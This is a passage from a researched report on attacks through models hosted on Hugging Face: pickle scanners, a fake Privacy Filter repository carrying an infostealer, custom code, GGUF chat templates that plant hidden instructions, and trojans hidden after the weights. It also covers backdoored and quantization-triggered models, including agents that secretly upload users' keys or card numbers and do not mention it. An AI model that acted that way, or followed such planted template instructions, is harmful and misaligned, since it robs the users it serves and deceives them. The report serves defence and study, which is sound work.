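DynaHug loads each model in isolation, counts its system calls and compares them with those of harmless models made for the same task. It did very well when trained and tested on text models. The first test used models for many other tasks, and DynaHug flagged all of them. A host that adopted it would need to train a separate version for each task and trust the uploader's description of the task.

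ModelScan's figures in the second test also leave out about a fifth of the files because it could not analyze them, so a user would have received no verdict on those files.

### Scanners that look at how a function is used

DITTO tries to solve the `getattr` problem by recording what a file does with each function it fetches. It lets PyTorch or another library find the pickle in the usual way, then takes over before any instruction can do harm. It goes through the instructions one by one, recording the risky ones instead of executing them. It then removes the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether the file only rebuilds a model.

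DITTO caught all 92 malicious files among the 1,051 and raised an average of seven false alarms on the 959 harmless ones, taking about four seconds per file. Qin and colleagues built both the tool and the test collection, so other researchers still need to test it on files they choose themselves.

The verdicts also depend on which language model DITTO uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old model, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, all of them obvious demonstrations. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In about a third of the standard version's false alarms, the language model's explanation described the file as harmless, but its verdict was "likely malicious". An attacker might also hide text in a file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once and DITTO still detected the attack, but they accept that a more skilful attempt might work.

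JFrog takes a similar approach and says its scanner eliminates 96% of the false alarms from the other scanners on Hugging Face. Its announcement does not say what share of attacks the scanner misses. A tool can remove false alarms by warning less often, so the 96% figure does not show how accurate the scanner is. However, JFrog's reasoning about `getattr` agrees with what the two academic teams found.

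### Many warnings for each malicious file

Even an accurate scanner gives mostly false warnings when malicious files are rare. Suppose a scanner catches all 41 malicious models among the 105,000 from Hugging Face and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 1,050 false alarms, so only 41 of its roughly 1,090 warnings, or under 4%, are right. If only the two real attacks count as malicious, fewer than one warning in 500 is right.

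The four static scanners did worse in practice. At least one of them flagged 565 of 10,000 models, and eight of those 565 (1.4%) were malicious.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the host does with a warning. In the first example, blocking every flagged file would block about 25 harmless models for each malicious one. Labeling the files would do less damage, but people may ignore the labels. The host could also have a person check each warning. With 6,600 new repositories a day and a 1% false-alarm rate, reviewers would see about 66 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, that is 11 hours of work, which two people could manage. At the 5.6% rate of the four scanners combined, it would take about eight people. The estimate leaves out new commits to old repositories, and some pickles would need far longer than ten minutes.

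A shift from pickle files to safetensors would also make the warnings more reliable. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of the popular new repositories they studied. If the same share of the 105,000 models had one pickle file each, there would be about 9,800 files to scan. DITTO's rate of 0.7% would then produce about 68 false alarms, and roughly two warnings in five would be right. This estimate is rough, because less popular repositories may use pickle more often and many hold several such files.

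### How long it would take to run every model

ModelShield's median time was 12.3 seconds per model, so half the models took less than that and half took more. For 3.27 million repositories, slightly more than the number of models Hugging Face listed in late October, one machine would need:

3,270,000 × 12.3 seconds = about 40.2 million seconds, or 466 days.

The median scan time gives too low an estimate for scanning the whole site, because it ignores how long the slowest models take. Some models took almost five minutes, which raised the mean to 17.8 seconds, and the mean gives a total of about 673 days. For PickleScan, the median of 0.07 seconds gives less than three days, but the mean of 3.26 seconds gives about 123 days.

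Both ModelShield figures exclude download time and come from a test that capped file size. Some repositories also contain several models. But a host already has the files on its servers and can run many machines at once. At the mean speed, thirty machines would get through the backlog in a little over three weeks. One machine handles about 4,900 models a day, so a few would then be enough for new repositories, though new commits would add to the work.

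A host could also scan every file statically and then run only the ones that are flagged. In the sample of 10,000, static scanners flagged 5.65%, so this would cut the 673 days to about 38. It would also spare reviewers many false alarms, since ModelShield raised none on the harmless files in its test. But it would miss any malicious file that got past every static scanner, which is what the people who uploaded the "bypass" models were trying to make. To catch those files too, the host would have to run every upload that can contain code.

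## Scripts and custom code that come with the model

The scanners in those tests read or load model files. A repository can also contain ordinary programs, such as a Python script or a Windows batch file (a list of commands that Windows runs in order). An attacker who uses one doesn't need to tamper with the weights. If the student's email sorter came with an installation script that copied people's saved passwords, every model scanner could still correctly find no code in her safetensors weights.

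ClamAV reads scripts, but a malicious script may contain very little for it to match. An attacker can keep the harmful program on another website and upload only a few lines that download and start it. The download looks ordinary because many legitimate scripts fetch weights or software the same way. The attacker can also replace the program at any time, which probably would not trigger a new scan because it creates no commit on Hugging Face.

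### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open model that finds and masks personal information in text. Soon afterwards a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face. Its model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's PDF about the model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the card differed from the original only in its instructions to download the repository and run a batch file on Windows or a Python script on Linux and macOS.

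The attack then went through these stages:

1. The Python script ran some decoy code, with a dummy model and invented training output, so that it looked like a normal model loader.
2. A function whose name suggested a check for damaged files fetched a command from a public text-sharing site.
3. The script ran that command in a hidden window. This worked only on Windows, and on other systems it failed without an error message.
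4. The command downloaded a second batch file, which asked for administrator rights, told Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore what came next, and started the final program under the guise of a browser update.
5. The final program, about 1 MB in size, took screenshots and collected browser passwords, login cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and selected files. It then sent everything to an outside server.

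The harmful program was never in the repository. Running the script on an isolated machine would have revealed more than reading it, but not necessarily enough. ModelShield, for example, generally warns only after a harmful result, and it runs on Linux, where this script would have fetched the command and then failed. The final program also looked for signs of an analyst's machine, such as a small disk or little memory, but HiddenLayer still observed it sending data from a test machine.

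In its first notice, on 7 May, HiddenLayer advised people who had run the script to change their passwords and do a full antivirus scan. By the next day it was telling them to wipe the computer. It also warned that the stolen cookies could let an attacker into an account without a password or a second login step.

HiddenLayer did not report what the badges on the page showed, so it is not publicly known whether ClamAV flagged either file. It is unclear whether VirusTotal's results on the site cover scripts. The model scanners probably gave no verdict. Xray, JFrog's commercial product, checks nine file types for malicious code, all of them model or data formats. Whatever the badges showed, the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list.

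The `trust_remote_code` setting did not protect anyone either, because the users started the script themselves.

### Six earlier repositories

Some of the accounts that had liked the fake model also followed an account called anthfu. HiddenLayer found six repositories under that account, all uploaded on 24 April, about two weeks before it found the fake Privacy Filter. Each contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. The repositories were named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and five of the six names included "GGUF". Choosing GGUF because it stores no Python objects would not have protected someone who ran the script.

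The people behind the campaign are unknown. In late April one of its web domains was also distributing a program connected to an earlier attack on npm, a host for JavaScript packages. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware in that attack is attributed only to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. HiddenLayer calls the two campaigns "possibly linked", and the shared domain doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

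The campaign used seven repositories. ModelShield found four real attacks inside the model files of about 329,000 models that spring and summer. These numbers don't show whether attacks through scripts or through model files are more common, because they come from very different searches and nobody has run a comparable search of scripts. They do suggest that attackers who want victims, unlike researchers who want to get past a scanner, see little need for a cleverly crafted pickle file.

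### Likes, downloads and the trending list

The fake model reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and digits.

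The malware probably reached far fewer computers than TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported. The article based its figure of more than 240,000 on the download count, but a program can download the same repository thousands of times, many people download a model without running everything in it, and the malware worked only on Windows. Neither HiddenLayer nor Hugging Face has published a number of victims.

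The inflated numbers may still have made the model look trustworthy. A visitor who had never heard of Open-OSS would see OpenAI's description, a quarter of a million downloads and first place on a list that Hugging Face publishes. Siddiq and colleagues say people may overlook warnings when a model has many downloads, though they assume this rather than measure it.

Hugging Face has a stronger duty to check repositories on the list than obscure uploads, because the list directs people to them. The list is also short enough for people to check. Spending ten minutes on each of the top 100 repositories every day would take about 17 hours, which is work for two to three people. In this case, they would have found an unknown publisher offering a copy of OpenAI's model with a batch file that the original did not need. Attackers could keep their uploads just below the cut-off, but they would then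 reach fewer people.

### How many repositories run their own code

The fake Privacy Filter relied on people starting a script by hand, while custom code runs less noticeably, as part of loading the model. Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories that contain custom code on five hosts and ran four analysis tools on that code. The last four columns give the share of those repositories in which each tool flagged something.

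| Host | Repositories with custom code | Share of all repositories | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 3.2% | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% | 46.2% | 38.5% | 0% | 11.5% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 75.0% |

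The first column adds up to 46,097, which the researchers round to 45,000. The number of separate projects is lower, because OpenCSG imports repositories from other sites. The researchers identified custom code on the three largest hosts by a tag or file names, so some of these models may load without that code.

Repositories with custom code have become much more common on Hugging Face since late 2022, when only a few dozen appeared each month. The monthly number peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen-3. Siddiq and colleagues connect the surges to major releases, after which thousands of people publish adapted versions. Each version can include its own copy of the code, and any copy could contain a change that the original developers never saw.

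Repositories often contain Python files that are not used to load the model. The researchers therefore traced which files the loading process could reach and analyzed only those, 67,009 of 128,487. They may have missed some reachable files, because Python programs can select which code to call while running.

### What the four tools flagged

Three of the tools (Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL) look for careless or risky programming, not for attacks. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's alerts were about `assert`, a common statement that stops a program when a condition is false. Semgrep's alerts were more serious, since most concerned code that opens pickle files or runs text as code. An attacker could exploit such code in some circumstances, but its presence does not mean the author intended harm.

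More than 98% of CodeQL's alerts on Hugging Face (34,132) warned that the code compared a secret in a way that could leak it through timing. Siddiq and colleagues take this as a sign of poor security habits, but a simpler explanation may be that programmers use the word "token" both for a login secret and for the pieces of text that a language model reads. A tool that relies on variable names could easily confuse the two. The same confusion might account for some of the 10,097 "hard-coded passwords" that Bandit reported.

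YARA is the only one of the four that looks for malware. It compares files with patterns written by security researchers, and Siddiq and colleagues gave it 7,657 of them. It flagged 2,562 repositories on Hugging Face, but 83% of the matches were for a pattern that identifies a 3D-drawing file format. Most of the other matches shown in the results were for text associated with virtual machines, the simulated computers that analysts often use. Malware does look for virtual machines, as the fake Privacy Filter's final program did, but the name of a virtual machine in a file is very weak evidence of malware.

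The paper's results section therefore treats the matches as weak indicators rather than clear evidence of malware. Its conclusion refers less carefully to "malicious code" in the category of virtual-machine checks. The interpretation in the results section fits the data better, and the study reports no confirmed attack in any of the 46,097 repositories.

OpenMMLab's results are a reason to read all these percentages with caution. People review every contribution there, yet YARA and Bandit each flagged 12 of its 16 repositories, the highest shares in the table. YARA's most common matches included two audio file formats.

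Siddiq and colleagues also ran ClamAV, Picklescan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories, and none of them found anything in the code that runs at loading. The last three mainly examine saved model files, so their results are no reassurance about this code. ClamAV does read Python, so its result is some evidence against widespread known malware, but little evidence against a short script that downloads its harmful part later.

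The study therefore shows that tens of thousands of repositories could run harmful code on users' machines, but not how many do.

### What developers think the setting does

Siddiq and colleagues also read what developers write about `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`, its PyTorch Hub equivalent. They collected posts from GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face forum and kept 612 that discussed the settings in some depth. Two researchers chose the posts separately and agreed only moderately on which were relevant, so a senior colleague resolved their disagreements.

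Some developers misunderstood what they were agreeing to when they enabled the setting. The most dangerous mistake was thinking that it only lets a library read a model's metadata, when it lets the repository's Python files run. Others confused it with choosing a particular version of a model, and believed that doing one automatically did the other. Some assumed that the setting works the same way for every model and library.

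Even developers who knew that code would run were often unsure which files would run, or whether the code was isolated from the rest of their computer. Some refused to turn the setting on and edited the model's files by hand instead. Others asked the maintainers of the main libraries to include the model's code so the setting would be unnecessary.

Many posts were about technical problems unrelated to security. People wrote that a model failed to load, or that turning on `trust_remote_code` had no effect, sometimes because one piece of software did not pass the setting to the next. A developer who runs into these problems is likely to think of the setting as a fix for an error message, and to turn it on the next time something breaks.

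The posts can't show how common these mistakes are. People write to a forum when they are confused or stuck, so the posts probably exaggerate how common confusion is. But they also leave out people who copied the setting from a tutorial without thinking about it.

### The hosts' reply

The hosts answer that users don't have to run this code. Hugging Face's *Loading models* says users must turn on `trust_remote_code` to load a custom model. It advises "extra precaution" despite the malware scans, and suggests specifying a commit so that the code cannot change later. On this view, the host has provided a warning and a safe default, and users are responsible for deciding whether to run the code on their own computers.

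There are good reasons to host custom code and let users choose whether to run it. More than 98% of models on Hugging Face have no custom code, so most people never need the setting that allows it. If a host refused the code for new model designs, developers would post it on GitHub instead, where people run strangers' scripts every day.

The Diffusers library's warning, reproduced in *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), is also reasonably clear. It says that the repository contains custom code, names the file, links to it and explains which setting allows the code to run. Anyone who reads it should understand that the setting does more than load descriptive data.

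But many people may never see the message, because it appears when someone tries to load a custom model with the setting off, and code examples on model cards often turn the setting on. Siddiq and colleagues found no warning beside the setting in those examples, although Hugging Face does show a banner on the page. A user who copies such an example allows the model's code to run without being asked first.

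The message also leaves the user to open the file and judge it. Few people who want to try a model can do that, and the page includes no such review. Choosing a specific commit helps only if someone has checked that commit. Some developers confuse this precaution with the trust setting, so they may wrongly believe they have taken it.

Refusing custom code has not always protected users. Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran found that the recent Diffusers flaws all arose because the library checked for custom code at one step and loaded it at another. If the files differed between the two steps, code could run without the user's permission. Hugging Face moved the check to the loading step in a version released six weeks after Zafran's report. Mascellino reports about seven million downloads of the library a month, though many are automated.

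Zafran found a related problem in transformers that affects people who have agreed to run custom code. In some cases the library could fetch a newer version of the code than the one that was current when loading began, and it printed a warning but ran the code anyway. A reputable publisher, or someone who had stolen that publisher's account, could add harmful code briefly and then remove it, so that only a few users received it. Hugging Face had acknowledged the problem by the time Zafran published its findings in July 2026. Naming a specific commit for both the model and its code protects against this, provided that commit is safe.

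The July intrusion at Hugging Face began partly through a loader that ran an uploaded dataset's own code on the company's servers. Hugging Face has since closed that route.

Siddiq and colleagues want hosts and libraries to run custom code in a sandbox by default and to show a summary of the risks when a model loads. None of the five hosts they studied had a comprehensive sandbox for this code. Sandboxing seems feasible for many models, which need their own files and the GPU but not the user's documents or passwords. A user who wrongly chose to run a model's code would then suffer less harm. A sandbox would not have stopped the fake Privacy Filter, because its victims ran the script outside any library that could have confined it.

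## Chat templates and hidden data inside GGUF files

A sandbox limits what a program can do to a computer but doesn't affect a language model's answers. The chat template in a GGUF file can change those answers without running any code outside the program that loads the file. A GGUF file can also carry data unrelated to the model. In November 2026 a researcher found attackers on Hugging Face using both techniques.

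### The parts of a GGUF file

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a report for the security project Malspark, describes the layout of a GGUF file. The parts come in this order:

1. A header and a table of settings, which usually includes the chat template.
2. A table that lists each block of weights and its position.
3. Some padding, so that the weights start at a convenient position.
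4. The weights.

Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, a desktop app for running models, read the weights at the listed positions and ignore everything else. If the last block of weights ends at byte 1,005,000 of a 1,200,000-byte file, the remaining 195,000 bytes are unused, but the model loads and answers as usual, with no warning. The safetensors library would refuse a file with extra bytes like these.

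Developers usually publish a model's full-size weights, and volunteers often convert them into smaller GGUF files by storing each number less precisely. In April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who downloads a volunteer's file has to trust the volunteer as well as the developer, because the volunteer can change the chat template without altering the weights.

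### How a template changes an answer

A chat template could add the sentence "Answer in rhyme" whenever the user's latest message contains the word "weather". A user who asks for a recipe would get a normal reply, but one who asks about the weather would get a poem. The chat window would show only the user's question, even though the model also received the added instruction.

The template only joins pieces of text, as every chat template does. It does not open a file, start a program or contact another computer, so a tool that watches for those actions will not flag it. The added sentence can also go into the system prompt, where an operator normally puts instructions. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's messages.

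A host can't treat all text added by a chat template as suspicious, because legitimate templates add text too. Many insert a default instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", and models that use outside tools need a description of each tool in the prompt.

### The 2024 flaw in a loading program

In 2024 the researcher Patrick Peng reported a different problem, in llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models from Python. The package did not run templates in a restricted mode, so a malicious one could run code on the computer of anyone who loaded the model. The developers fixed this in version 0.2.72. JFrog reports that other GGUF programs, such as Ollama, do not have the flaw.

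The unsigned blog infosecge describes a similar 2026 flaw in SGLang, a program for running models on servers. The flaw let a GGUF file run code.

Developers can fix flaws like these by restricting the template engine, but this does not stop the rhyming template, because a fully updated program will still insert whatever text the template specifies.

### Pillar's report and the hosts' answer

Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, reported this second problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes a demonstration in which Pillar changed the chat template of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The model then inserted a malicious script into web pages it wrote for the user, but answered other requests normally.

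Pillar also found that Hugging Face's page displayed the template from only the first GGUF file in a repository. Repositories often hold the same model in several sizes, and their templates can differ. A visitor could read a clean template on the page and then download a file with a different one.

Hugging Face asked for more information and replied on 13 June that the issue was how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the point in future designs. Pillar contacted LM Studio on 20 June, and LM Studio replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing models and choosing trusted ones.

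Neither company has published further reasons, but there is a reasonable case for their position. The template does what the format allows, and the attacker has not broken into anything. Someone who wants a model to give bad answers could also train it to do so, and no host promises that the models it stores are honest. A host that vetted text added to templates would have to judge the purpose of thousands of unusual templates, most of them harmless.

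Pillar replied that this leaves nobody responsible. It said LM Studio loads the template automatically and does not show it in its model search, so users cannot easily do the review that LM Studio expects of them. Pillar has a commercial interest because it sells a product that checks templates, but its point about the display is hard to dismiss. Only Hugging Face can decide what its pages show, and it could show every file's template without judging any of them. When the 2026 paper appeared, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio had committed to a fix.

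### Tests on 18 models

Pillar then worked with Fujitsu's researchers to test whether the method works on models other than Phi. Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights). They ran each model with its original template and with an altered one, in each case with and without a trigger phrase in the question.

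In the main test, each model answered 500 factual questions per condition. The altered template instructed the model to give plausible but wrong answers when a prompt contained the trigger, which was an ordinary request for precision.

| Model family | Correct with the original template | Correct with the altered template and the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% |
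| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| Average of the 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The wrong answers were fluent. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model correctly answered the priesthood under normal conditions but answered medicine under the altered template. The phrase alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Accuracy changed by 6 points for GPT-OSS, so the paper's claim of no measurable harm to ordinary questions fits that model less well than the others.

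In a second test, the template contained an instruction to include a web address chosen by the researchers. Models included it in about 90% of triggered answers when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the answer's formatting and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it without the trigger.

The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on four engines (programs that run models), namely llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The success rates differed by less than 5% on average, as one would expect, because each engine builds the same text from the template before the model starts computing.

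The drop from 90% to 15% is less surprising than it looks, because the models followed the instruction as they would have if an operator had typed it. The danger is that the operator did not type it and cannot see it. Fogel and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better were easier to misuse in this way, though they did not establish that one causes the other. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

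### Models that can act

An agent that can run commands or make purchases can do much more damage than a model that only gives a wrong answer. In one demonstration, an agent bought two items from a mock shop. When the payment form appeared, the template added an instruction to send the buyer's details elsewhere. In all four trials, the agent sent the test card number to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In another demonstration, a coding agent added a harmful script to a web app in all five trials without telling the developer.

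The team also ran three models through 3,868 episodes of two standard agent tests. On one, AgentDojo, Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's task in 61% of triggered runs, GPT-OSS-20B in 69% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. No model did so in more than 0.8% of runs without the trigger. Qwen3-8B's rate was lower mostly because it concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning. Its record does not suggest that it recognised the instruction as malicious.

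Existing defences against planted instructions helped little, because they mark or filter text from emails and web pages, while the template's text arrives as part of the system prompt. One defence cut Mistral's rate on the second test from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate task.

The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face to test whether its scanners would flag them. The scans raised no warnings, and the researchers then removed the files. The scanners look for malware and code that attacks the computer, and were not designed to catch a sentence addressed to a model.

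### Searches by Splunk and Canary

To find out whether anyone uses the method outside the laboratory, in January 2026 Splunk, which makes software for analysing security data, searched the 156,838 GGUF models then listed on Hugging Face. Hodgkinson explains in *Trust at Inference Time* that the team fetched only about the first 20 MB of each file, which contains the template, to avoid downloading the weights. After removing duplicates and formatting differences, the team had about 50 templates for people to read. They compared the templates shown on model pages with those in the files and found only harmless differences. Hodgkinson concluded that the attack was plausible but not in use.

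The search covered about 219,000 files, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million three months later, so it probably missed most files in repositories with several sizes. The reduction to 50 may also have been too aggressive. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) put the number of models with distinct templates at around 2,600 in the same month.

Canary, a free tool, analyses a template's structure without running it. It looks for attempts to run code and for conditions that depend on what the user wrote, especially those that add an instruction. An early summary, *Canary*, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 models. Twenty tried to run code through the kind of flaw Peng had reported, and four changed the model's behaviour.

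The PyPI download page for *c4nary* gives a later count of 28 among 192,032 repositories. Again, four of them changed the model's behaviour. The clearest example made the model insert a link and hide the reason for it. All 28 looked like tests or research.

The tool's developer reviewed the 28 and found no false alarms. The review does not show how many malicious templates Canary missed, and the developer acknowledges that an attacker could get past the tool by wording the instruction unusually. The count also covers only one representative file per repository, and 52,378 of those files had no template.

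Splunk did not report any of these test files. Some may have appeared after January, and others may have been among the templates that no person read.

### Malspark's search

On 26 November 2026, Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. According to Faisal, 226,310 of them contained GGUF files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Malspark read 572,184 chat templates without running them. Malspark also looked for data after the weights.

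| Search | Coverage | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk, January 2026 | 156,838 models, about 219,000 files | The start of each file | Nothing malicious |
| Canary, 2026 | 192,032 repositories, 137,698 templates | Templates, one file per repository | 28 templates, apparently tests or research |
| Malspark, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories, 572,184 templates | Templates and data after the weights | Five malicious repositories |

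The five cases Malspark reports appear to be real attacks. Its total probably excludes demonstrations like those Canary found, so the two results do not conflict.

Two of the five repositories came from one new account and offered "uncensored" versions of language models. Each file had a Windows trojan after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that loading programs do not read. The trojan could steal browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and webcam video, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

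Loading the model did not start the trojan; the user had to run a command that extracted it from the model file and started it. The account first published both files with clean templates, on 22 and 24 November according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). It replaced the templates on 26 November, according to Düzgün. The new templates made the model begin every answer with the command.

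Before 26 November, a search that read only templates, such as Splunk's or Canary's, would have passed both files. A check for data after the weights could have caught them on the day they were uploaded.

The other three repositories, from a second account, contained no trojan. When a common phrase appeared in the user's message, their templates added a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. All three repositories held the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than those in the agent tests and may often have failed to carry out the instruction.

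### Why the scanners stayed quiet

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. GGUF files contain no pickle data for a pickle scanner to examine. An antivirus program could in principle recognise the trojan, but one of the two files stored it compressed, which removes the patterns these programs look for.

File size may have been a simpler obstacle. KIberblick notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the site's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB. ClamAV therefore skips most large models, whatever their format. Judging by its name, one of the trojan files held a model with 9 billion parameters, which would take up about 4.5 GB at half a byte each, a common size for GGUF.

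### Downloads and victims

The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, including 1,946 for the two with the trojan. 黃 (2026) reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the total had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face had taken all five down.

Malspark's headline gives the first figure as "2400+ Victims", although its text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected computers is probably much lower, because the trojan needed Windows and a user willing to run an unexplained command. The template in files downloaded before 26 November did not include that command. No one has published a count of infections. People with the early files still have the trojan on their disks, though nothing in the files starts it.

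All five repositories were still online when Malspark published its report on 27 November. KIberblick checked two days later and found that Hugging Face had disabled them all. The copy on Ollama was still up, with 173 downloads, and its hash matched the one Malspark had published.

### Checks that users and hosts could add

Malspark released a free tool, gguf-radar, with its report. The tool inspects the template and looks for hidden data without running anything, and it can rebuild the file without the extra parts while leaving the weights unchanged. According to 黃, it can also check a file on Hugging Face from its web address, without a full download. KIberblick had not tested it and advised people to read its code first and run it in isolation, which is sensible for a tool that was two days old.

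A user can also load a reviewed copy of the template, for example from the original developer, instead of the one in the file. Companies could compare the two automatically, and Fogel and colleagues published a script for this. They warn that a comparison would flag many harmless files because many organisations change templates for good reasons. For example, they found that adding protective text to both the template and the system prompt made models refuse 12.5% more malicious requests on average.

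Hosts can check templates more easily than most other things they store because so many files share the same ones. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in GGUF files in April 2026. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 13 weeks. If the January count of 2,600 is comparable, about six new templates appeared each day, which would take an hour to read. Attackers could flood the review queue with slight variations, but a sudden run of near-copies would itself be suspicious.

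A host could check for extra data without interpreting it, by comparing the end of the last block of weights with the length of the file and flagging any difference. Programs such as llama.cpp could refuse files that fail this check, as the safetensors library does. The check would not find data hidden inside the weights, a technique researchers first demonstrated in 2021.

Hugging Face disabled the five repositories, but press coverage up to 2 December mentions no new check at Hugging Face or Ollama for templates or for data after the weights.

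## Harmful behaviour in the weights themselves

A GGUF file with an ordinary template and no extra data can still hold a model that someone trained to do harm. Malware scanners check what a file can do to the computer that opens it, while this harm comes from what the model writes or does. People disagree about whether hosts should screen for such models, partly because some publishers hide what their model does and others advertise that it will answer any request.

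### How a hidden trigger works

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small language model that answers questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. Khilar then trained it on extra examples that began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and agreed with whatever the user had suggested. A model trained this way still answers about 88% of questions correctly when the phrase is absent, but repeats the user's mistake almost every time when it is present. Researchers call the phrase a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

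This kind of training changes only the numbers in the weights. The file keeps the same tables in the same shapes, and the program that runs the model does the same arithmetic with them. A malware scanner therefore has nothing to find, and saving the weights as safetensors does not remove the harmful behaviour.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats backdoored models as a separate problem from malware and cites Anthropic research in which further safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour.

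The danger is greater if the model can run commands. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) retrained two Qwen models as software agents, with the date as the trigger. Once the date in the system prompt reached 2026, the agents ran the command the user wanted and added one that uploaded the user's passwords and keys. They did this for at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others, and never mentioned the upload in their replies. On 18 standard tests, the smaller model lost about six points but the larger one scored about as well as it had before retraining, so a good benchmark score doesn't show that a model has no trigger.

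### Models that misbehave once compressed

Most people who run language models at home use compressed versions. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits. If it rounds to one decimal place, for example, 0.31 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Two models with slightly different weights can therefore turn into the same compressed model, even if one behaves well and the other does not. An attacker can publish the well-behaved one, which becomes harmful when somebody compresses it.

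In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed that this works with GGUF. They used three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and nine GGUF formats, and tried to hide three behaviours: writing insecure code, refusing ordinary requests and mentioning McDonald's. The table gives their results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, in one of the 4-bit formats.

| Measure | Original model | Manipulated model, full precision | Manipulated model, compressed |
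|---|---|---|---|
| Code in which a security checker found no flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Score on a general-knowledge test (insecure-code model) | 65.9% | 65.7% | 64.6% |

At full precision, the manipulated model wrote safer code than the original, so a programmer who tested that version would have reason to choose it. The researchers could also target all nine formats with a single model, though less evenly. Between 24% and 86% of its answers mentioned McDonald's, depending on the format.

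A further test used four small chat models that normally refuse most harmful requests. The manipulated versions complied with 0% to 15% of such requests at full precision, much like the originals, and with 75% to 94% after compression.

An honest volunteer may compress the model and unknowingly publish a harmful GGUF file, so the attacker does not have to do this step. A host that tested only the original would find nothing wrong. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends testing the compressed model in the form that people will use.

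Comparing a model's full and compressed versions can reveal more than testing either alone. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) does this for adapters, small add-on files that adjust a model. The harmful adapter's weights looked statistically normal, so the researchers ran it with both versions of the base model and looked for new mistakes. This check needs questions with known answers for the adapter's task, which a host would rarely have.

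Other researchers try to repair the compressed model. Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before compression restored the original level of security. The right amount differed between models, and too much made them worse. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) instead stores a small correction alongside the compressed weights. One manipulated Qwen model complied with no harmful requests at full precision and with 82% when compressed, and the correction brought the rate back to 0%. A lighter version of the correction, which adds about 3% to the model's memory use, left a rate of nearly 10% in one case.

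ReQOR repairs a model without establishing whether anyone tampered with it, so a host could apply it to every compressed model but could not use it to identify attackers. It also needs the full-precision version and assumes that version behaves well, so it would do nothing about "Quartz ledger:".

### How well researchers can find triggers

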